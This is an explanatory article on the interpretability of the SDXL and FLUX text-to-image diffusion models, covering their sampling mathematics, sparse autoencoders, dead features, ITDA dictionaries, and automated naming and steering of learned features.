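# Interpretability of text-to-image diffusion models: how visual representations form and interact in SDXL and FLUX

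## How SDXL and FLUX turn noise and a prompt into an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until an image remains, guided by a written description called the prompt. Stability AI released one such model, SDXL, in 2023, and Black Forest Labs released the FLUX.1 family in August 2024. Anyone can download the weights of SDXL and of two FLUX.1 variants, so researchers outside the companies can study their internals. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network uses them to produce its output.

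As an image generator turns noise into a picture, it must compute numbers that determine where a dog stands, what its fur looks like, and whether the scene is a photograph or a cartoon. Looking for these numbers requires some knowledge of how the model works, and SDXL and FLUX differ considerably in how they combine the prompt with the image.

### The latent and its decoder

Both models work on a latent, a small grid of numbers that represents an image in compressed form, rather than on pixels. An autoencoder compresses an image into a latent, and its second half, the decoder, turns a latent back into pixels. In both model families, the latent has one eighth of the image's height and width. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, SDXL's latent is 64 by 64 with 4 numbers (channels) at each position, for a total of 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 in the pixel image. FLUX.1's latent has 16 channels,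 according to the analysis of the public code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), so it holds 65,536 numbers at the same image size.

*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports that the diffusion network determines most of an image's composition, while a better autoencoder improves local, fine-grained detail. Some of the finest texture therefore comes from the decoder, and studying the diffusion network alone cannot explain it.

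The encoder is used mainly in training, to convert real images into latents. To generate a picture from a prompt, the model starts with a latent of random numbers, denoises it over one or more steps, and decodes it once at the end.

### What the network predicts

Training takes the latent of a real image, $x_0$, and blends it with a grid of Gaussian noise, $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon$$

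The blend is all image at one end of the time scale $t$ and almost all noise at the other. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the prompt.

SDXL's network has to predict the noise. Its schedule has 1,000 noise levels, along which $a_t$ shrinks and $b_t$ grows so that $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$, and training reduces the squared difference between the network's guess $\hat\epsilon$ and the true $\epsilon$. In generation, a sampler calls the network at noise level $t$ and uses the guess to move to a lower level $s$:

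$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{z_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{a_t}, \qquad z_s = a_s\,\hat{x}_0 + b_s\,\hat\epsilon$$

The first equation subtracts the estimated noise, leaving an estimate of the finished latent. The second adds back a smaller amount of the same noise. This is the update rule of the DDIM sampler, which Podell and colleagues used to generate sample images in 50 steps. If $s$ is the noise-free end, $b_s$ is zero and the step returns the estimate.

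FLUX.1 is a rectified flow model, which means that the blend runs along a straight line between image and noise, $z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$. Its network has to predict the velocity, the change in the blend as $t$ grows. On a straight line that is the same everywhere, $v = \epsilon - x_0$. A sampling step follows the predicted velocity backwards:

$$z_s = z_t - (t-s)\,\hat{v}$$

Take a single number of the latent, with an image value of 2 and a noise value of −1. At $t = 0.75$ the blend is −0.25 and the velocity is −3. A step to $t = 0.5$ gives −0.25 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.5, exactly the half-and-half blend of 2 and −1. (Greenberg counts time the other way, with 0 for noise and 1 for the image, which flips the signs.)

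Like a noise prediction, a velocity prediction implies an estimate of the finished latent, which for velocity is $\hat{x}_0 = z_t - t\,\hat{v}$. With either kind of model, a researcher can therefore stop at any step and decode the estimate to see the final image predicted at that point.

One step is not enough to produce a sharp image, even though the lines from noise to image are straight, because lines that belong to different images cross. A network that minimises squared error outputs the average of all the targets compatible with its input. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, argues for straight paths partly because they could in principle be followed in one step, but it also notes that the best prediction from pure noise is the mean of the data. With a prompt, that would be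 the mean of all pictures fitting the prompt, which is a blur. Later steps start from a half-formed picture, which rules out most of the alternatives, so the average becomes sharper.

Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulations on two datasets, ranking them by image quality and agreement with the caption. Plain rectified flow, which uses straight lines between noise and image, had an average rank of 5.67, well behind noise prediction with the schedule of the older Stable Diffusion models, at 2.88. Rectified flow ranked best, at 1.54, when training drew the middle noise levels more often than the extremes.

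### A prompt in SDXL Turbo

Given a prompt such as "a red fox asleep on a stone wall", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns each token into a vector that also reflects the words around it. SDXL has two CLIP text encoders, which learned from pairs of images and captions. It joins their outputs into 2,048 numbers per token. One encoder also produces a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt.

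A U-Net with 2.6 billion parameters does the denoising. For a 512-pixel image, it shrinks the grid from 64 by 64 to 32 by 32 and then to 16 by 16, and then enlarges it again. Convolutional layers, which mix neighbouring positions, work at every size. Podell and colleagues left transformer layers out at the largest size for efficiency, and put 2 in each transformer block at the middle size and 10 in each block at the smallest.

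SDXL Turbo is a fast version of SDXL with the same kind of network. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) examines four of its 11 transformer blocks: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. The names give each block's position, counting from zero, so down.2.1 is the second transformer block in the third stage of the downward path. All four blocks work on a 16 by 16 grid. Each of the grid's 256 positions corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels and holds a vector of 1,280 numbers. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations.

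Inside a block, every layer begins with attention. Each position computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every possible source. The better the match, the more of that source's value vector the position takes in:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. In self-attention the sources are the other positions of the image, so the fox's tail can match the fox's head. In cross-attention the sources are the prompt's tokens, and this is where "red" and "fox" enter the picture. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position on its own: it expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result again.

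None of these layers overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector at its position, the residual stream. For a whole block this comes to

$$D^{\text{out}} = D^{\text{in}} + T(D^{\text{in}}, c)$$

with $c$ for the encoded prompt. The term $T$ is the block's own contribution, and it is what Surkov and colleagues analysed. The encoded prompt $c$ is identical for every block and every denoising step. Image positions draw on it, and nothing flows back.

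### The same prompt in FLUX.1

FLUX.1 uses a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT) instead of a U-Net. Esser and colleagues introduced this design because they considered a fixed text representation a poor way to give an image model a prompt. Greenberg's description of FLUX.1 is unofficial, but the developer's own paper, *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), describes the same two types of block.

FLUX.1 also passes the fox prompt through two encoders. T5-XXL, a language model with about 5 billion parameters, produces a vector for each of 512 text positions, while CLIP produces only the pooled embedding. FLUX.1 groups the 64 by 64 latent into 2 by 2 patches, which gives 1,024 image tokens, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Linear layers convert each text and image token to a vector of 3,072 numbers. The image grid stays the same size throughout the network.

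The first 19 blocks of FLUX.1 are double-stream blocks. Text and image have separate weights and residual streams, and they interact only in joint attention, where all 1,536 tokens supply queries, keys and values. The token for "red" and a patch of fur can therefore each draw on the other. FLUX.1 then joins the two streams into one sequence and passes it through 38 single-stream blocks, which apply the same weights to both kinds of token and run attention and the MLP in parallel rather than in sequence. The whole transformer has 12 billion parameters.

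A text token in FLUX.1 starts each denoising step as the output of T5, but it can absorb information about the image from the first block on. Halfway through the network, the position of "fox" may therefore no longer hold only the meaning of the word.

The pooled CLIP embedding takes another route. FLUX.1 combines it with the timestep into one vector, which sets scale, shift and gate values in every block. In the notation of Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, slightly simplified, the MLP of a double-stream block acts on its stream as

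$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + g \odot \text{MLP}(\text{AdaLN}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

AdaLN normalises the activation, then applies the scale and shift. The gate $g$ scales each channel of the MLP's output before it enters the residual stream. The scale, shift and gate are constant for a given prompt and step, which makes the network much easier to analyse one step at a time.

It is not yet clear how much the pooled route matters. *NanoFLUX* (Chavhan, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) replaced the prompt-dependent values in FLUX.1 schnell with averages over a small set of prompts, taken separately at each timestep. A score that predicts human preference changed by only 0.01, from about 11.5, so the route adds little to general quality. It could still carry particular concepts, and *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) suppresses a concept by altering both the pooled embedding and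 the text tokens.

### Guidance and distillation

Sampling from such a model as it stands tends to give pictures that follow the prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance tightens the connection. At every step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} + w\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

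With $w = 1$ the empty pass cancels out. For their sample images Podell and colleagues used 8.

The double pass complicates experiments because an intervention's effect depends on which pass it changes. Surkov and colleagues found a direction in SDXL's activations that adds tiger texture. When they added it in both passes of the SDXL base model, no texture appeared, even at twice the strength that worked elsewhere. Adding it only in the pass with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it from the empty pass worked best. The formula explains why. If adding the direction shifts the network's output by $\delta$, the result shifts by $\delta$ when it is added to both passes, by $w\delta$ when it is added only to the prompt pass, and by $(2w-1)\delta$ when it is also subtracted from the empty pass. At a guidance scale of 8, these shifts are 1, 8 and 15 times $\delta$, assuming the network responds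 in proportion.

Distillation removes the second pass that guidance requires and most of the steps. A student model is trained to reach in a few steps the result its teacher reaches in many. SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL and needs one to four steps, by default without guidance. FLUX.1 dev was trained to reproduce the effect of guidance, so it takes the guidance scale as an input and needs only one pass per step. Konovalova and colleagues ran it with 28 steps at a scale of 3.5, and ran the faster FLUX.1 schnell with 4 steps and no guidance. Sources disagree about schnell's teacher. Greenberg names FLUX.1 pro, whose weights are not public, while Chavhan and colleagues name FLUX.1 dev.

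The distilled models are the easiest to study. SDXL with 50 steps and guidance calls its U-Net 100 times for one picture, and a block may do something different each time. SDXL Turbo can make a picture in one call, so each block runs only once. However, a distilled model may do within its layers what the original does over many steps, so a finding about SDXL Turbo may not hold for SDXL. There is some evidence that findings carry over, since the directions that Surkov and colleagues learned from one-step SDXL Turbo also reconstructed the activations of its four-step mode, and of the SDXL base model over 20 steps, with little loss.

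### Interventions, and why single neurons are hard to read

An activation may be high wherever the picture shows fur even if the network does not use it to draw fur. Researchers can test this with a causal intervention. They change the activation during generation, keep the prompt and starting noise the same, and compare the new picture with the old one. Surkov and colleagues chose their four blocks this way. They removed the contribution of each of the 11 blocks in turn, on five prompts, and kept the four whose removal changed the pictures most. They judged the change by eye, so the selection is rough. Mazur and colleagues intervene more finely in FLUX.1 by multiplying one learned feature by a chosen factor. A factor above 1 strengthens the feature, one between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative one inverts its contribution. A changed picture shows that the output depends on what the researcher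 altered, but not that the network makes the same change on its own, since a large enough alteration can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

A neuron is one number in the hidden layer of an MLP. Each of the four blocks in SDXL Turbo has 51,200 neurons, 5,120 in each of ten MLPs. Intervening on single neurons is difficult because many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron were active for beards, wet stone and printed letters, its activity alone would not show which of them is present, and increasing it to get a longer beard might also put lettering on the wall. The usual explanation is that there are more visual properties worth representing than there are neurons, and few of them occur in any one picture, so a network can spread each property over many neurons and use each neuron for many properties.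 A smaller difficulty is that neurons in SDXL can also take negative values, and it is not clear what a strongly negative value would mean for a neuron that responds to beards.

This is why researchers are interested in sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Surkov and colleagues compared these directions with neurons by using each to transfer visual properties from one generated image to another, across nine kinds of edit. For the same amount of disturbance to the original image, the learned directions came closer to the desired change in every category except object deletion, though neurons were still useful. The result is consistent with neurons being polysemantic but doesn't prove it, because a property spread over many neurons, each with a single meaning, would also be easier to move as a single direction.

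### The open models of late 2026

Black Forest Labs introduced FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1, in November 2025. Its large open-weight version, FLUX.2 dev, has 32 billion parameters. Dr. Web's *FLUX.2* reports that it has a new autoencoder and processes the prompt with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral. Two small versions, both called FLUX.2 klein, followed in January 2026 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing* reports that both are also available in undistilled form for research.

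In July 2026, Black Forest Labs (2026) announced FLUX 3, a model trained jointly on images, video and audio. The company's newest open-weight image model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, followed on 15 October 2026. It has 5.6 billion parameters and comes in base and step-distilled versions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) ranks it ahead of two other current open models, Qwen-Image 2.1 (7 billion parameters) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion), based on the company's own evaluations. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) presented a newer model on 3 December. That model is available through the company's API, and businesses can license FLUX weights.

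Most interpretability results are for older open models, namely Stable Diffusion 1.x, SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1. One exception is *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), which studies FLUX.2 by copying text-token activations from one image-editing run into another to test whether they carry information about the reference picture. FLUX.2 still has double-stream blocks followed by single-stream blocks, so methods made for FLUX.1 should be usable on it. Specific findings transfer less easily. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 klein as having 5 double-stream blocks, 20 single-stream blocks and a Qwen3 language model as its text encoder. A result about the eighteenth double-stream block of FLUX.1 therefore has no direct counterpart in this model.

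## How sparse autoencoders split activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, called the dictionary. In SDXL Turbo, for example, the activation vector could be the 1,280 numbers that the down.2.1 block adds at one patch of the image. The dictionary is the same for every patch and every prompt. Each entry, or feature, has a direction, and on a given patch it has an activation, which is the amount of that direction in the sum. If one direction stands for fur and another for a shade of orange, a person can read a patch of the sleeping fox as a short list of such features and their amounts.

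A dictionary usually has more features than the vector has numbers, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, but they can come close. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a $d$-dimensional space can hold at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ vectors of length 1 in which no two have a dot product above $\varepsilon$. With 1,280 dimensions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, that is about 1.8 million vectors. Neural networks seem to use such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The small overlaps do little harm when few features are active, but they add up when many are, so the sum has to be sparse.

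### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder computes the feature activations $s$ from the activation vector $h$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{act}})\big), \qquad h' = b + \sum_j s_j f_j$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. The encoder subtracts a learned bias vector $b$ from the input vector and multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$ to give each feature a score, which $b_{\text{act}}$ raises or lowers by a fixed amount. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The unit vector $f_j$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$, and the decoder adds $b$ back.

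Here is an example with invented numbers. Activations have three numbers, both biases are zero, and the dictionary has four features:

- fur: $f_1 = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$
- orange: $f_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$
- grass: $f_3 = (0,\ 1,\ 0)$
- stone: $f_4 = (-0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$

Let each encoder row equal the matching decoder direction, which is how Surkov and colleagues start their training. A feature's score is then its dot product with the activation. For a patch of the fox with $h = (2,\ 1.6,\ 2.55)$, the four scores are 2, 3, 1.6 and −0.64. With $k = 2$, the SAE keeps orange and fur:

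$$h = 3f_2 + 2f_1 + e = (2,\ 1.8,\ 2.4) + (0,\ -0.2,\ 0.15)$$

The last vector is the error, and its squared length is 0.0625. Grass scored 1.6 although the sum does not need it, because the directions for orange and grass overlap by 0.6, and three units of orange alone give grass a score of 1.8. An SAE that kept every positive score would add 1.6 units of grass, raising the squared error to about 3.3. Training can also reduce the problem by making the encoder rows differ from the decoder directions, so that grass no longer responds to orange.

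Older SAEs allow any number of active features and add a penalty on the sum of their activations, because gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly. TopK fixes the count instead. The usual recipe comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper on language models, and its loss is

$$L = \lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - e' \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called AuxK, deals with dead features, which have stopped activating. A feature that never gets into the top $k$ has no influence on the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal from the first term. AuxK takes the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and trains them to predict the error $e$ that the live features leave. Their prediction is $e'$. The weight $\alpha$ is small, typically 1/32, and the extra term increases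 training compute by about 10%.

### The SDXL Turbo recipe

Surkov and colleagues trained one SAE for each of their four blocks, using the block's update rather than the residual stream. Training on updates helps compare what the blocks contribute to an image, because a feature found in the residual stream could come from any earlier layer. However, if a block reads a property from the stream without changing it, that property may not appear in the update.

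To collect training data, Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo in one step on 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions for web images. With 256 positions per image, this gave 384 million vectors per block. The SAE processes each vector separately, without access to those of neighbouring patches, and uses the same weights at every position. The main dictionaries have 5,120 features, four times the length of the vector. At the end of training, they found no dead features, defined as features that had not activated for 10 million vectors.

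They measured reconstruction quality on 100 new prompts with explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. A perfect copy scores 100%, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0%.

| k | Features | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 56.0% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 5,120 | 67.8% | 50.8% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
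| 10 | 640 | 62.8% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 73.7% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 67.1% |
| 20 | 640 | 69.9% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 5,120 | 78.8% | 66.5% | 70.6% | 74.2% |

Explained variance increases with both the number of active features, $k$, and the size of the dictionary. From a baseline of 640 features and $k = 10$, doubling $k$ adds 8.5 percentage points in mid.0, while making the dictionary eight times as large adds 7.3. In down.2.1, the larger dictionary adds more, 10.9 points compared with 7.1 from doubling $k$. Surkov and colleagues tested values of $k$ up to 160, and explained variance increased throughout.

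They called $k = 10$ a good compromise between sparsity and reconstruction and used it for many of their picture studies, but they chose $k = 160$ as their best setting for transferring properties between images. A person can look through ten features at a patch and form an idea of what the block is adding there. Using 160 features is still sparse compared with 5,120, but the sum then has one eighth as many terms as the original vector has entries, which is too many for a person to read patch by patch.

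Explained variance is also a poor measure of how much the lost part matters to the picture. Surkov and colleagues replaced each block's update with its reconstruction during generation and compared the new image with the original by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that is zero for identical images. At $k = 10$ and 5,120 features, down.2.1 had the highest explained variance of the four blocks, 73.7%, but also the largest change in the image, with an LPIPS of 0.26, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for the other three. The picture probably depends heavily on down.2.1, so losing a quarter of its variance changes the image more than losing two fifths of mid.0's.

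Because the SAE's reconstruction has errors, Surkov and colleagues test a feature by adding or subtracting a multiple of its decoder direction from the original update, rather than running the reconstruction through the model. The picture then keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture.

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network but does not explain how the features there produce later features. The MLP's nonlinear function separates the features of an SAE before the MLP from those of an SAE after it, so a researcher has to estimate the connections between them separately for each input. Mazur and colleagues use transcoders instead for this reason.

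### Two recipes for FLUX.1 schnell

Two groups have trained SAEs on the image stream of FLUX.1 schnell at double-stream block 18, the last of the 19 if the count starts at zero. Surkov and colleagues chose this block because its activations were larger than those of other layers, and because tests that removed layers, copied activations between runs or applied simple steering all suggested it was influential. They again trained on the block's update in one-step generation. For each of a million prompts, they kept the vectors at a random tenth of the 4,096 image positions, which gave about 410 vectors of 3,072 numbers each. The dictionary has 12,288 features, and $k$ is 20. They present steered images for this SAE but no reconstruction scores.

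In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream instead. They also used one-step generation, but with smaller images (256 by 256 pixels), and trained each SAE on 30 million vectors. Most of their experiments use double-stream block 18, but they also trained SAEs at double-stream block 9 and single-stream blocks 9 and 18.

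When Shabalin and colleagues first trained SAEs, over 99% of the features died, with or without AuxK, leaving fewer than 1,000. Yet the reconstruction looked adequate, with more than 60% of the variance explained, and the surviving features seemed interpretable. The team then examined the activations and found that a few dozen directions held most of the variance in the residual stream, which would be unusual in a language model. After they normalised the inputs so that every direction had the same variance, fewer than 30% of the features died.

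### Why features die

Concentrated variance harms an SAE in two ways. First, the squared-error loss favors fitting the largest direction before the others. Suppose one direction in the activations has a variance of 150 and 100 other directions have a variance of 1 each. An SAE that describes only the first direction explains 150/250, or 60%, of the variance but captures nothing else about the image.

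The second is the competition for the top $k$. In the same example, a feature aligned with the large direction typically scores around 12 or −12, while one aligned with a small direction scores around 1. If at least $k$ features have a substantial component along the large direction, with the right sign, they take the top $k$ places on nearly every input. The others never activate, so they receive no training signal and stay dead.

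Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found this pattern in an extreme form in Evo1, a model of genomes, where 4 out of 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance. They also describe a second cause, which may be the more common one. If the activations have a large average $\mu$, the part of a feature's score that comes from the input splits in two:

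$$w_j \cdot h = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (h - \mu)$$

The value that determines whether a feature activates has a constant part and a part that depends on the image. If one coordinate is always close to 1,000 while the rest vary by about 1, a feature with a weight of +0.01 on that coordinate gets +10 on every input and is always active, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never activates. The random starting weights therefore determine which features can activate before the SAE has learned anything.

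Simon and colleagues measure the severity by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, the size of the average relative to the size of the variation around it. When $\gamma$ is above about 3, the share of features that are dead at the start under TopK is close to

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t_k$ is the number of standard deviations a feature needs to be in the top $k$, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 vectors. With 8,192 features, $k = 64$ and a $\gamma$ of 15, the formula gives 98%, and two layers of protein models with that $\gamma$ did start at about 98%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ranking by $\gamma$ agreed well with the ranking by dead features (a rank correlation of 0.89).

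In principle, the bias $b$ could learn the average and solve the problem, but it learns slowly. In a layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, it had captured less than 0.3% of the average after 100,000 training steps. AuxK only trains dead features whose scores are positive, so it does not help a feature stuck at −10. Setting the bias to the average from the start works much better. For an SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with learned thresholds instead of TopK, this reduced the share of dead features from 67.7% to zero. It was not enough for Evo1, where 73% of the features were still dead at the start. There, Simon and colleagues needed PCA whitening, which Shabalin and colleagues also used for FLUX.

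Whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components, the directions of greatest variance, then subtracts each component's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The SAE trains on the result, and the inverse transformation maps its reconstructions back to the original space. Because whitening removes both the offset and the unequal variance, the recovery in FLUX does not show which of the two had caused the dead features. Shabalin and colleagues attribute them to the unequal variance. They also report that standardising each coordinate without the rotation worked about as well, which fits their observation that the high-variance directions in FLUX mostly coincide with single coordinates of the residual stream.

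The role of the large coordinates is unclear. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that they may represent CLIP image embeddings, the patch's position, or the noise in the latent. The last is plausible for a rectified flow model, which must retain some representation of the noise because it outputs the difference between noise and image. If so, an SAE without whitening uses much of its capacity to describe the noise. But whitening gives equal weight to reconstructing directions that hardly vary, some of which may not affect the image.

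Training on updates could plausibly prevent dead features, because an update excludes any constant offset that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. These results don't establish that it does, since the two FLUX recipes also differ in image size, amount of data, dictionary size and $k$, and Surkov and colleagues report the absence of dead features for SDXL Turbo, not for FLUX. The percentages of dead features are also only roughly comparable, because they depend on how long one waits for a feature to activate. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that some features it had counted as dead still activated occasionally, but far too rarely for its observation window to catch.

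### Dictionaries made of stored activations

Shabalin and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use gradient descent. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) introduced it for language models as an alternative to SAEs that takes less compute. The method builds its dictionary from actual activations. It goes through the training data and tries to reconstruct each activation from the dictionary so far. If the error exceeds a threshold, it scales the activation to length 1 and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary.

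ITDA has no learned encoder either. It uses matching pursuit, which picks the entry that best matches the activation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder until it reaches a set number of entries. In the fox example, it would pick orange first, with a coefficient of 3. Subtracting orange leaves (2, −0.2, 0.15), which lowers the score of grass from 1.6 to −0.2, so fur is picked second. Matching pursuit removes the overlap between orange and grass when it subtracts orange, whereas an SAE scores all features at once and has to learn to discount that overlap. ITDA's coefficients can be negative, unlike those of an SAE, but large negative ones were extremely rare in the language model that Leask and colleagues checked.

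The method's main advantage is speed. Leask and colleagues needed about 1% of the training time and data of an SAE. For GPT-2, a small language model, training took 8 minutes instead of 2 to 8 hours. The input each entry came from can also be looked up and serves as a rough label, though it can mislead. One entry for the language model Llama 3.1 came from the word "a" but responded most strongly to offers of help with homework. In an image model, it is likewise unclear what each entry represents, because a stored patch of a red woollen hat might match other patches for being red, woollen or part of a hat.

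ITDA reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs on language models, but Shabalin and colleagues found that it generally did better on FLUX at similar dictionary sizes. They trained their SAEs on only 30 million vectors, compared with the hundreds of millions usual for language models, so longer training might change the ranking.

In the examples Shabalin and colleagues looked through, SAE features tended to represent concrete objects such as hats and faces, and to cover most of the object. ITDA features more often represented colours, textures or regions, and were active at fewer, more scattered positions. This may be because an activation stored by ITDA includes everything about its patch, while an SAE can average over thousands of patches showing hats and keep what the hats have in common.

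So the method with the better reconstruction did not find the more useful features, and the first SAEs on FLUX explained over 60% of the variance even though almost their entire dictionary was dead. Both results limit what one can infer from a good reconstruction. It shows that sums from the dictionary come close to the activations, and a dictionary with poor reconstruction is certainly missing something. But many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data, and the network need not use the directions of any one of them. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes that the interpretability of SAE features can vary between training runs. Reconstruction does not measure whether a feature means anything, so researchers try to determine that by looking at images.

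### Naming the features

The basic way to interpret a feature is to find the images in which it is most active, mark the active areas and look for what they share. Each dictionary has thousands of features, so both groups automated this with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o to name the features of down.2.1. For each feature, it received five unrelated images, then a series of images with increasing activation, then the five images with the highest activation. It also received copies of the last two groups with the inactive areas masked out. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, then gave a name of at most 15 words. For the other three blocks, where features have subtler effects, the names were not good enough to use.

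Even in down.2.1, some feature names are debatable. GPT-4o called feature 1 "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", although one of the feature's top images came from a prompt about an unfinished bar with stools and a wooden counter. Surkov and colleagues labelled it "kitchen tables" in their NeurIPS slides. Both names fit some of the evidence, but an experimenter who relied on GPT-4o's name might expect the feature to make a room look expensive.

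Surkov and colleagues scored the feature names with CLIP, which can rate how similar an image is to a text. Names had an average similarity of 0.21 to the images in which their features were most active, against 0.12 for random images. Even images generated from the names reached only 0.25, so 0.21 is fairly high. They also tested whether a feature activates when a prompt resembles its name. For each feature, they took the 100 prompts closest to its name and generated the images. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of them, compared with 6% for the random baseline. The feature may have been inactive in the other 40% because its name was bad, because it was narrower than its name, or because the image didn't match the prompt.

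Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the features of their SAE, which has 64,000 features and $k = 64$. They gave the model the top images for a feature, with the active areas painted blue, and prompted it to describe each image and then state the common pattern. In a second call, the same model judged the name against a single image with the blue marking and returned a score from 0 to 1. The prompt for this call included instructions to be very critical and to mark down vague descriptions.

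### Are SAE features easier to name than neurons?

By this measure, SAE and ITDA features in FLUX.1 schnell scored about the same, and MLP neurons generally scored lower. A few neurons scored extremely high, however. They were active over connected areas with a consistent meaning, and Shabalin and colleagues think the model probably uses them to generate the image.

Surkov and colleagues made a similar comparison for SDXL Turbo without naming the features. They took ten random images from the top 5% for each feature and averaged the CLIP similarity over all pairs. In down.2.1, the average was 0.76 for SAE features, 0.65 for neurons and 0.66 for the first 50 principal components. Random images scored 0.57, and images from the same prompt scored 0.89. The SAE's advantage was 0.07 in up.0.0 and up.0.1, but only 0.03 in mid.0. Scores within each group varied by about 0.1, which means many neurons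 must have outscored many SAE features.

Such scores have several limitations. CLIP compares whole images, so it undervalues a feature that responds to collars on any kind of clothing and overvalues one that occurs only in product photographs. The judge for FLUX uses the same model as the namer, so the two may make the same mistakes. It also checks only whether the name fits the marked area, so a feature that responds to some hats and ignores the rest could still get full marks for "hats". The test by Surkov and colleagues, which uses prompts close to the name, is better in this respect. All the scores focus on strong activations, so they don't show what a feature means when it is weakly active, and the FLUX comparison leaves out features that never activate.

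Shabalin and colleagues also worry that their pipeline may give high scores to features that track simple properties such as colour. A feature for "red areas" is easy to name and confirm, and any system that processes images will contain directions that correlate with red. They point to earlier work in which SAEs on transformers with random weights also gave interpretable features. Running the same pipeline on a FLUX model with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the images alone, but they left this for future work. The worry seems justified, since SAE and ITDA features got similar scores despite the difference between hats and patches of colour.

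### Steering FLUX.1 with the features

One can test a feature's name without relying on a judge by adding the feature to an image and checking whether the result fits the name. Shabalin and colleagues added a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream of FLUX.1 schnell, mainly at block 18, within a chosen rectangle of the image. The effect often matched the images in which the feature was most active, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, a feature for anime style changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

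They generated images in seven steps and steered during the first five, because steering in all seven left visible artefacts. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and required much more complex prompts. These observations come from selected examples, without success rates.

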